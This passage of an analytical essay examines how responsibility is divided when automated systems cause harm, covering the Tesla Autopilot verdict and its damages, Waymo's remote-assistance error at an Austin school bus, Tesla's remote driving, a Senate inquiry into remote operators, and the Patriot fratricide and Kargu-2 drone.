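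Tesla also responded to each alleged defect. It argued that of more than 70 models with driver assistance in 2019, only one, a Cadillac, limited where drivers could use it. Cadillac had to choose suitable roads in advance, Tesla said, because the car let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Only four of the models used a camera to monitor the driver, according to Tesla. It also argued that braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and perhaps collisions from behind. Tesla said the software that had detected the Tahoe was running in "shadow mode", which collected data for future features and could not steer or brake.

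Tesla's argument about braking is convincing because Florida law requires juries to judge a product by what was technically possible when the company made it, and the plaintiffs did not identify a car from 2019 that would have stopped. Uber's engineers had faced the same problem with false alarms, and Tesla's car at least gave the driver normal control of the brakes.

Tesla's answer on monitoring is weaker. It argued that McGee was in control because the car had detected his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds, but he was groping for a phone with one hand, so the sensor revealed little about his attention. Comparisons with other cars also count for less when Tesla's own records show that one driver triggered the safeguard 23 times and often reset it within minutes. Without adding a sensor, Tesla could have stopped drivers from cancelling a strikeout by shifting into Park.

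On appeal, the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that ordinary consumers would not expect a car to take back control while they steer and accelerate. This does not quite fit the facts, because McGee was accelerating but, according to Bloom's order, the car "continued to steer". The brief also says he overrode every safety feature, which goes further than the order does, since whether pressing the accelerator affected emergency braking was still in dispute.

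The Chamber treats the failure to warn in a similar way. It argues that nobody needs to tell drivers that speeding through a stop sign while searching for a phone is dangerous, and that more warnings would only teach people to ignore them. That danger is obvious, but the plaintiffs' more specific complaint was that a car that steers itself and follows traffic may not stop for a vehicle parked straight ahead, which many people would not guess.

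The Chamber's argument about incentives is harder to answer. The plaintiffs claimed that the Model S needed location limits, a driver-facing camera and braking for objects outside its lane because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. Tesla might therefore have avoided liability by selling the car without driver assistance. If the assistance prevents more crashes than it encourages, a rule that makes companies afraid to offer it could lead to more deaths. The brief adds that any safety feature, including seat belts, may embolden a few reckless people.

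But Autopilot, unlike a seat belt, takes over some of the driving, and a driver who has less to do has less reason to pay attention, as the vigilance experiments showed. The NTSB had investigated a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016 and recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to suitable conditions and find better ways to sense whether drivers are paying attention. Tesla did not respond to that report. It later argued that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had rejected the recommendations. Five years after the 2019 crash, NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak checks on drivers with a high degree of control. That later finding is weak evidence of what Tesla knew in 2019, but the NTSB's recommendations show that the risk was foreseeable.

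Brett Schreiber, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, described the verdict as one of shared responsibility and, according to CBT News, called it "not an indictment of autonomous vehicles as a whole". Shared responsibility was the better reading of the evidence, because McGee's lapse was serious and easy to avoid, and Tesla had made such lapses easier to repeat.

The victims were bystanders, which may also have mattered. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* contrasts the case with the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Jurors who think a driver was careless have less sympathy for a claim on that driver's behalf, but Benavides and Angulo had made no decision about Autopilot.

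### How 67 and 33 percent became $243 million

On 1 August 2025 the jury put Tesla's share of the blame at 33 percent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025). It assigned the other 67 percent to McGee. The jurors valued the harm at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo's injuries and the rest for Benavides's death. Tesla had to pay its share of this, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish:

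$$0.33 \times 129 + 200 = 42.57 + 200 = 242.57 \text{ million dollars}.$$

McGee was not a defendant and had settled with the plaintiffs separately. His 67 percent share of the fault therefore reduced what Tesla owed but did not determine what he paid.

The jury reached the percentages by comparative judgement, not by a formula. Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility could not have supplied them, because those degrees are not shares of a total. The 33 percent does not show how much weight the jurors gave to the monitoring, the braking, the choice of roads or the warnings, so engineers can't tell from it what to fix. Nor does it necessarily mean that the jury found Tesla careless. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla on appeal, points out that the plaintiffs relied on strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it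 took reasonable care.

Florida law sets a much higher standard for punitive damages, which require clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Before the trial, Bloom wrote that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla "acted in reckless disregard of human life" to develop its product and maximize profit (Fortune, 2025). The foundation disagrees, arguing that Tesla met industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less to blame than the driver. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash. Bloom distinguished that case because it had not reached trial, but the foundation replies that the parties there had already finished gathering evidence.

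The percentages also affect the limit on punishment, which in Florida is normally three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied this to the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla's supporters apply it to the company's own share:

$$3 \times 42.57 = 127.71 \text{ million dollars}.$$

The Chamber illustrates the difference with a company that is 1 percent responsible for a $1 million loss. It would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3 million in punitive damages if the limit depended on the whole loss. That result seems hard to defend, and the Florida Supreme Court used the reduced figure when assessing an award in an earlier tobacco case. If the appeal court accepts only this argument, Tesla's total bill would fall to about $170 million, but the division of responsibility between McGee and Tesla would stay the same.

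In February 2026 Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia, in case No. 26-10858. Its objections concern the design, the damages, and the evidence about other crashes, Musk's statements and Tesla's handling of the car's data. The attorneys general of all three states want the court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and its latest entry is dated 9 July. No decision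 seems to have followed by early December.

### What an override settles

Many people have treated the driver's override as settling the Katy case. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* describes the NTSB's finding as clearing the software. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*, more cautiously reports that the finding suggests the software was not to blame, although the headline has a human steering the car. The NTSB reported on the accelerator and the speed, but it did not say who or what was steering, and it left the probable cause open.

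The pedal data contradict the idea that the software sped up on its own, but they do not show why the driver pressed the pedal. He told police that he had passed out while using driver assistance. Investigators found searches on his phone for complaints that Full Self-Driving was "too timid" and "not aggressive enough", which suggests that he may have wanted the car to go faster. But he could also have pressed the pedal when he fainted, or mistaken it for the brake. Pressing it deliberately would be a grave operator fault. If he lost consciousness without warning, he hardly chose to press it, and it would be fair to ask how a system meant to supplement an attentive driver responds to an unconscious one. Prosecutors have charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla.

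Cars let drivers override the automation because software sometimes brakes for a hazard that isn't there, and a driver with a truck close behind needs to be able to accelerate. If the software could always override the accelerator, it would create a new danger and make it harder to hold the driver responsible. Designers can still keep emergency braking on after the driver presses the accelerator, sound an alarm when the automation stops controlling the car's speed, or limit power if the driver presses hard when the road ahead is about to end. Each option has drawbacks. Limiting power, for instance, will occasionally hold back a driver who has a good reason to accelerate.

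An override therefore shows where a command came from, and in Katy that may explain most of the crash. It does not show whether the driver understood what the car had stopped doing, or whether the design encouraged the driver to press the accelerator or should have limited the effect. In Key Largo, McGee set the speed by pressing the accelerator, but the case against Tesla rested mainly on the three months in which the car had repeatedly let him use Autopilot again. Neither the NTSB nor NHTSA, which has opened its own investigation of the Katy crash, has yet reported whether anything comparable happened there. If the software was still steering towards the end of the street at 70 mph without an alarm, Tesla would still have to defend its design, even if the driver was the main cause.

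## Robotaxis that ask or obey remote staff: Waymo and Tesla in 2026

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, but people elsewhere can still influence what it does. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, employs remote assistants who answer queries from its cars. Tesla's remote staff can also drive its robotaxis at low speed. In one incident in Austin, Texas, a Waymo assistant's only input was a single word.

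### One question about a school bus

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out, so Texas law required other drivers to stop and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then used the next lane to overtake the bus.

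According to the NTSB, the Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo, before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

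Some news coverage went further than the board had. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) appeared two days after the board published these facts, but the board had called them preliminary and had not determined a probable cause. Shepardson (2026) wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing traffic prompted the car to ask its question, but the board gave only the order of events.

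### Who decided to go?

The agent answered a factual question wrongly. That was an operator fault if the agent could see the signals properly, but the board has not yet reported whether that was the case. The bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arms, but the agent presumably had only the view from the Waymo car. The three cars that overtook the bus drove between it and the Waymo, so they may have briefly hidden the stop arms. The agent may also have taken the moving traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading.

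The question was also badly worded because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. An agent who couldn't see the signals might also have chosen "No" if the screen offered no way to report that. Waymo designed the question and the screen, so such a misunderstanding would be at least partly a system fault.

The software then acted on the answer. If the car would have waited after a "Yes", then both the agent's "No" and the software's acceptance of it pass the but-for test. Whether the software should have accepted it depends on how sure the car already was. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the software gave a 95 percent probability that the signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99 percent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals were active would be

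$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 0.16.$$

A one-in-six chance of driving past boarding children is far too high when the alternative is a short wait. A second, independent "No" would reduce it to about 0.2 percent. But if the car's initial estimate had been only 50 percent, a single "No" would have reduced it to 1 percent. To judge the software, investigators therefore need its estimate from just before the answer arrived.

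They also need to check that the agent's answer changed what the car did. In a 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, replying to an inquiry into remote staff, Waymo said that its cars resolve most of their questions before an agent replies, and that they sometimes ask even when they could confidently proceed. The car might have been about to set off anyway, as other Waymo cars had done the previous autumn.

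Waymo also chose the staffing and training. It measures agents on both accuracy and speed, and measuring speed could encourage hasty answers. When agents make a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification and retrains them. Retraining may help the agent, but it doesn't fix an ambiguous question or a poor view.

Waymo also had plenty of warning about school buses. Austin's school district had asked it to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school, and it had refused. Koopman, a safety engineer, notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in its cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Koopman offers these as subjects for discussion and does not predict the NTSB's findings.

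The agent's share of the fault will be unclear until the board reports what the agent could see. The case against the design is already fairly strong, because one wrong answer from the agent could send a car past a stopped school bus when the car could have stayed where it was.

### The recall and the incidents after it

Waymo's explanation of the earlier incidents involves only software. On 10 December 2025 it filed recall 25E-084 for 3,067 vehicles, all of which it had already updated. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to stay out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. A software release in August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software then sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

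Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes an incident in Austin in which a Waymo car stopped briefly, then started moving again while a student was crossing the street. According to NHTSA, another Waymo car in Atlanta stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and passed close to children who were getting off. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions. Its engineers identified the problem in October and sent out the fix between 5 and 17 November.

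Incidents continued, and on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as finding that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The public version of the filing leaves out the totals.

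This doesn't show that the fix failed. The defect affected cars on the road for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November, while the following year contained perhaps 35 school weeks. If the fix had cut incidents from two a week to one, there would have been 18 before it and 35 after it, so two-thirds would have come after the fix even though it halved the rate. But if the fix had removed the only cause, there would have been none afterwards.

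The violations evidently had more than one cause. If the agent's "No" explains the 12 January incident, that incident is not evidence that the old defect survived the fix, even though it happened afterwards. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. Waymo traces the defect to the August release, so any violations before then must have had another cause.

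Some of the incidents attributed to a failed fix may have involved cars that didn't have the fix yet. Waymo told the Austin district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place, and the district counted five incidents after that, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. But the rollout only began that day. At least one violation happened after the rollout was complete, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

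A software fix can also change how much the cars depend on remote staff. If an updated car waits instead of driving off, a remote agent has more time to give it a wrong answer. A good agent can also hide a weakness in the software by telling the car to stay put. To separate these effects, NHTSA would need to know, for each incident, which software the car was running, whether it asked for help, what answer it got and what it would have done without one. Waymo could estimate what the car would have done by replaying the recorded scene in a simulator without the agent's answer, much as Uber reran the Tempe crash with new software.

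Waymo gives a more favourable account. It believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026 it said it had made further improvements and received no citations since March. That is some evidence of progress, although schools were closed for part of that time and citations are issued only when a violation is detected. Austin's buses have cameras to detect violations, while Koopman notes that reports from Atlanta depend on people seeing them.

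Koopman disputes the comparison with human drivers and, based on a rough calculation from early 2026, estimates that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse. Five human drivers passed the bus on Oltorf Street, which shows that people often break this law too, but one morning on one street is too little evidence to tell whether people or Waymo's cars break it at a higher rate. The comparison also omits that a software defect can affect thousands of cars at once, whereas one person passing a bus doesn't make other drivers more likely to do it.

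The problem of cars stopping and then going may extend beyond school buses. In late November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles for two faults, including a failure to stay stopped when police directed them by hand, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### When the remote person drives

In the Tesla crashes, remote staff drove the car rather than just answering its questions. In May 2026, a Model Y robotaxi stopped on a dead-end residential street in Houston and needed help to leave. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that a remote driver took over and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. The crash injured nobody. NHTSA's file number for the report is 13781-15395.

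The two available accounts differ on how the car got near the stump. Walford writes that the remote driver took the car onto a grassy slope. 金融界's *特斯拉提交4份Robotaxi新事故报告，首次向美监管机构确认远程操作员* (2026), a machine-written article on a Chinese financial site, says the car drove onto the slope after remote assistance stepped in, and the operator hit the stump while trying to free the car. If the software took the car onto the slope, the remote driver was dealing with a problem the software had created. The operator was probably at fault for the whole crash if the remote driver took it there, unless the cameras did not show the stump.

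Signal delay is an unlikely explanation. At 2 mph, a car would travel only 27 cm during a delay of 0.3 seconds. At 10 mph, the highest speed Tesla allows its remote drivers, it would travel 1.3 m during the same delay.

Companies must report crashes involving automated driving systems to NHTSA, on a form with a field for the type of driver or operator. Tesla entered "Remote (Commercial / Test)" for the Houston crash. According to 金融界, this was the first time it had used that label in the 22 reports it had filed by July 2026. In the others, Tesla had left the field blank or indicated an operator inside the car. Yet remote staff had also been involved in crashes in July 2025 and January 2026, and the public learned of this only when Tesla released the descriptions of 17 crashes in May 2026.

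The entry in this field can change who appears to be at fault. If it is blank, a reader will probably assume that the automation drove into the stump. If it lists an operator in the car, the reader will ask why that person didn't brake. "Remote" correctly identifies who was driving, but does not show that the remote operator was driving only because the car couldn't get out of a dead end by itself.

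The labels also affect safety statistics. Leaving out the three remote cases would reduce Tesla's crash count from 22 to 19, or by 14 percent. That is reasonable for measuring how well the software steers, but misleading for measuring how safe the service is, because a robotaxi company that relies on remote drivers to rescue its cars should answer for those drivers' crashes.

The number has probably grown since July. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, counts five interventions by remote operators in the crash reports available in late November.

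A written description can remove some of the ambiguity. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a Tesla report from September 2026, which states that the automated driving system drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph, so a reader knows that the software was driving. But even a complete form of this kind would be little help with the Austin bus, where the agent never drove, because the field records who was driving, and whoever was driving may not have made the decision that mattered.

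### What the companies told the Senate

On 3 February 2026 Senator Edward J. Markey sent seven companies 14 questions about their remote staff. His office, not a Senate committee, ran the inquiry. The office published its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, on 31 March, and also published the companies' letters.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way signal delay |
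|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | No, apart from an emergency tool | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
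| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |

According to Tesla's letter to Markey, remote staff drive a car only after every other kind of help has failed. The car must be stationary before they can take over. Waymo's emergency tool lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo wrote in February that it had never used the tool outside training.

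Waymo was the only company to say how many remote assistants it had on duty. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the number at about 70 worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of its remote assistants are in the Philippines and hold local driving licences instead of American ones.

Markey's office treats the overseas staff and the delays as serious risks. The two possible causes it raises for the Austin error, a slow connection and the lack of an American licence, both seem unlikely. The agent was in Michigan, and a delay of 150 milliseconds hardly matters when the car is stationary and the query is about a stationary bus. The time an agent takes to look at the scene and reply matters more, and Waymo gives it only as "a matter of seconds". Connection delay matters much more for remote driving, and Tesla, the one company whose staff do that, did not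 give a figure.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo argued that the number of requests provides little information about performance, since its cars resolve most questions themselves, and that competitors could learn from the figure. May Mobility added that companies count remote help sessions differently, so the numbers would not be comparable. These are fair reasons to be careful with a single figure, but regulators could ask for separate counts of requests, answers and the times an answer changed what the car did.

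Waymo's staffing numbers are not enough to work out how often its cars ask for help. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week. If a request takes 10 seconds and the agents spend a tenth of their time on requests, they handle about 420,000 a week, or roughly one for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly trips. The estimate rises to ten per trip if they are busy all the time and falls to one for every ten trips if they are busy 1 percent of the time.

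The companies were also reluctant to discuss mistakes. Markey had asked about any crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported no such crashes or near misses. Waymo withheld its answer as confidential on 17 February, five weeks after the agent's "No" and two weeks before the NTSB made that "No" public. Waymo could have argued that passing the bus was not a near miss, but it did not discuss the incident in its letter. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter of 26 March, although two of its robotaxis had by then crashed during remote interventions.

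After publishing the report, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate the companies' remote operations. No federal standard sets qualifications, response times or staffing levels for this work, so investigators have little to compare an agent's performance with.

### Can the car refuse bad advice?

The companies' main defence is that the vehicle's software keeps control of the driving. A remote agent can suggest a route or supply a fact, but the software decides whether to act on it, and the vehicle can stop somewhere safe if nobody replies. Aurora writes that its trucks follow a suggestion only if they can do so safely. In an example from Waymo, a remote assistant proposed a path, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to cross that path. TÜV SÜD, an outside auditor, examined Waymo's programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance.

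Leaving the final decision to the car's software has an advantage over remote driving, because the software can react to a cyclist at once, whereas a remote driver sees the cyclist after a delay. The company also cannot easily blame an agent for everything that follows from bad advice, since its own software controlled the car.

Markey's office replies that the Austin car followed bad advice despite these assurances. One incident can't show how often that happens, but it does reveal a weakness in the argument. A car can reject a suggested path because its sensors detect a cyclist there, but the lane beside the school bus may well have been clear, and a collision check would then have found no reason to stop. The law requires drivers to wait even when the road looks empty because a child might step out.

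The car also had to ask because it might have been wrong about the bus, and software is least able to correct a remote agent on questions it can't answer reliably itself. Waymo's practice of asking even when the car is confident could help, but only if the car treats a disagreement with the agent as a reason to wait.

One possible safeguard is to give advice more weight when it makes the car more cautious. An agent could always tell a car to keep waiting for a school bus, but the car would need a second agent's agreement or a clear view of retracted stop arms before it moved. A single mistaken "No" would then only delay the car. But cars would sometimes get stuck behind a bus with a broken stop arm, and stationary robotaxis also cause problems. A power cut in December 2025 stalled nearly 1,600 Waymo cars, Walford reports, and NHTSA has told developers to keep their vehicles from obstructing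 emergency services. Waymo had taught its cars not to block buses for much the same reason, and that rule led them to drive past the stop arms.

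## Patriot and Kargu-2: weapons, and whether responsibility can go missing

On 23 March 2003, a US Army crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both airmen. The crew was operating a Patriot battery, which fires missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft, and its system had classified the jet as a missile. The roles were reversed in the Austin case, where a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer from a person.

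Official inquiries established who fired the Patriot missiles and why. Nobody has established the same for the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that may have chosen its own targets in Libya in 2020. Some philosophers argue that such a weapon can kill people without anyone being responsible for their deaths.

### A Tornado classified as a missile

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the British inquiry's findings. At 2:48 a.m. local time, the Tornado was at almost 18,000 feet and had just begun its descent. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They checked for a reply from the aircraft's IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which answers a radio query with a code. They found no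 reply and fired, having had about a minute to decide.

The Patriot's computer recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent also met those criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

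The crew's own check therefore added little, because the missing reply was already one of the reasons for the classification. Waiting might have given them better evidence, since the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed very risky to a crew who believed a missile was heading for them.

The crew also had little outside information. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it worked on its own, not that the software chose its targets. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. With more information about the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

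The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted kind, which all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor. But loading them might have made no difference, because the most likely reason the Tornado did not reply was a power failure, which could have stopped both kinds of reply.

The Tornado's crew did not know about the fault either. The ground crew had tested the encrypted IFF before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches in flight. But some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning, and there is no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. The airmen could have followed a procedure for returning without IFF, but only if they had known they needed it. The planners of their route had also not considered where the Patriot batteries were.

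### Why it is hard to blame the crew

The Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures, and that it attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's IFF. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

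It is hard to find an operator fault here. The broad criteria and the missing cockpit warning were system faults. The rules of engagement, the training and the route planning were faults in the organisations, because they were not part of either machine and the crew had no control over them. As with the permits in Kacianka's river example, the rules allowed the harm.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, concluded that the Patriot's design suited a different kind of war. Its operation was largely automatic, as it would need to be under heavy missile attack. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. They fired on friendly aircraft twice, or about once in every 20,000 sorties. In the second case the system classified an aircraft as a ballistic missile, and a third crew member died.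 Such mistakes were very rare per flight, but they made up

$$\frac{2}{9+2} \approx 18\%$$

of the targets the board's public summary describes. A crew could be right to think that the system almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile, and wrong to conclude that a missile symbol almost always meant a missile.

Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, similarly argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the Patriot needed stricter rules of engagement if it could not tell an aircraft from a missile. The coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft there was American or British.

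The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, with matching changes to the software, displays and training. Those changes are essential, because more authority would have helped the crew in Kuwait very little without better information. But the Patriots very probably stopped all nine ballistic missiles, and tighter control may lead a crew to hesitate when a real missile appears.

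### What the UN reported about the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a four-rotor drone that dives into its target. Its maker, the Turkish company STM, sells it as a loitering munition, a weapon that waits over an area before striking. In 2020 Turkey supported Libya's Government of National Accord against forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo, wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator.

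The Panel had not established that a machine had hunted people on its own, though much of the news coverage treated this as the first time one had. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a larger drone carried out the attacks. A weapon programmed to work without a link may also never have struck anyone that way. The passage names no victim, operator or date of a strike. March 2020, the date often given in news reports, is when the government's offensive began. The Panel dates its identification of the Kargu-2 in Libya to 27 May.

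*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case on the Red Cross's website, reprints an article from The Verge that was more careful than most. Even this article took "significant casualties" to mean Haftar's troops, when the Panel was describing losses of Pantsir air defence systems. Readers also can't tell where the claim about autonomy came from, because the Panel's footnote for its whole account of the fighting lists confidential military sources, UN reporting, published analyses and social media.

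STM denied that its drone had attacked targets autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. The EurAsian Times quotes STM's Güleryüz as saying that the drone used autonomy only to navigate and to tell humans, animals and vehicles apart, and that ethically "a human should be involved in the loop". TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* covers another Turkish denial, based on the argument that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order.

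These replies describe how people are supposed to use the drone, which may not be how they used it in Libya. Telling humans from vehicles is also a step towards choosing a target, and STM had advertised that the drone's onboard algorithms could respond to targets including people, though advertisements often exaggerate. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says it is impossible to tell whether the drones were autonomous. If they only locked on to targets and tracked them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) likewise notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

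The attack itself would probably not have revealed whether the drone was flying autonomously. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst, told The Verge that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control. The explosion probably destroys most of the drone's stored data, and a drone without a data link sends nothing back. Investigators would need the controller's settings or an honest account from whoever launched the drone.

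### The argument for a responsibility gap

Not knowing who is responsible differs from nobody being responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued for the second possibility in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004):

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it behaves and have enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of ordinary machines usually meet this condition, because the makers fix the machine's behaviour in advance and the operators can learn it.
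3. A machine that goes on learning during use changes the rules it follows, so neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict or control it.
4. If those changes lead to harm, nobody meets the condition in the first premise.
5. Society must therefore either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered:

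1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the risk, or if the weapon made a choice that they did not determine.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because the commander's orders did not determine the choice of target.
4. The machine cannot be responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
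5. No one else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Matthias's third premise doesn't fit the Patriot, which followed criteria that people had written. It may not fit the Kargu-2 either. If STM trained a neural network at the factory and the network did not change in the field, nobody could list all its rules, but STM could still have tested how often it mistook a farmer for a soldier. The first premise raises a different problem in Kuwait, where the crew had the authority to fire but could not see how weak the classification was. An army can separate knowledge from control by dividing up the work, even without a machine that learns.

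Sparrow's argument depends most on the premise about the commander. Sparrow accepts that a commander who uses an inaccurate weapon can be responsible when it goes astray, but considers an autonomous weapon different because it makes a choice. The argument therefore requires a machine sophisticated enough for its choices to relieve the commander of responsibility, but not sophisticated enough to be responsible itself. Neither case involves such a machine. A drone that recognises the shape of a person and dives at it is much closer to an inaccurate shell than to a machine of that kind.

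### Can commanders or groups answer for it?

If a weapon's choices are unpredictable, the commander can still be held responsible for the decision to use it. The doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. It does not apply directly to a drone, because a drone cannot commit a crime. But commanders also have duties of their own, such as taking feasible precautions to verify a target, and a commander who launches a poorly understood weapon may breach them.

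This works fairly well in principle for the Kargu-2. Whoever launched a drone that could pick its own targets decided where to send it and accepted the risk that it would hit the wrong people, so that person would bear some responsibility even if the software made the final selection. In practice, the Panel did not identify the person or show that the attacks were unlawful, since retreating fighters who have not surrendered are generally lawful targets.

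Deploying Patriots in Kuwait was reasonable given the missile threat. The mistakes were in the conditions of their use, such as the broad criteria and the missing communications equipment. Commanders should answer for those as well, but the chain of command was split. A US-led air operations centre had tactical control of all air defence, while the land forces' commander had operational command of the Army's Patriots. The reply shows that responsibility belongs higher up than the crew, but not which officer bears it.

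Isaac Taylor, in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?* (2021), argues that a group can be responsible for an autonomous weapon even when no individual is. His argument fits the Patriot case. The encrypted identification friend-or-foe (IFF) system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The people who had seen it fail may never have met the crew who relied on it, but the US military as a whole had the knowledge and the power to act.

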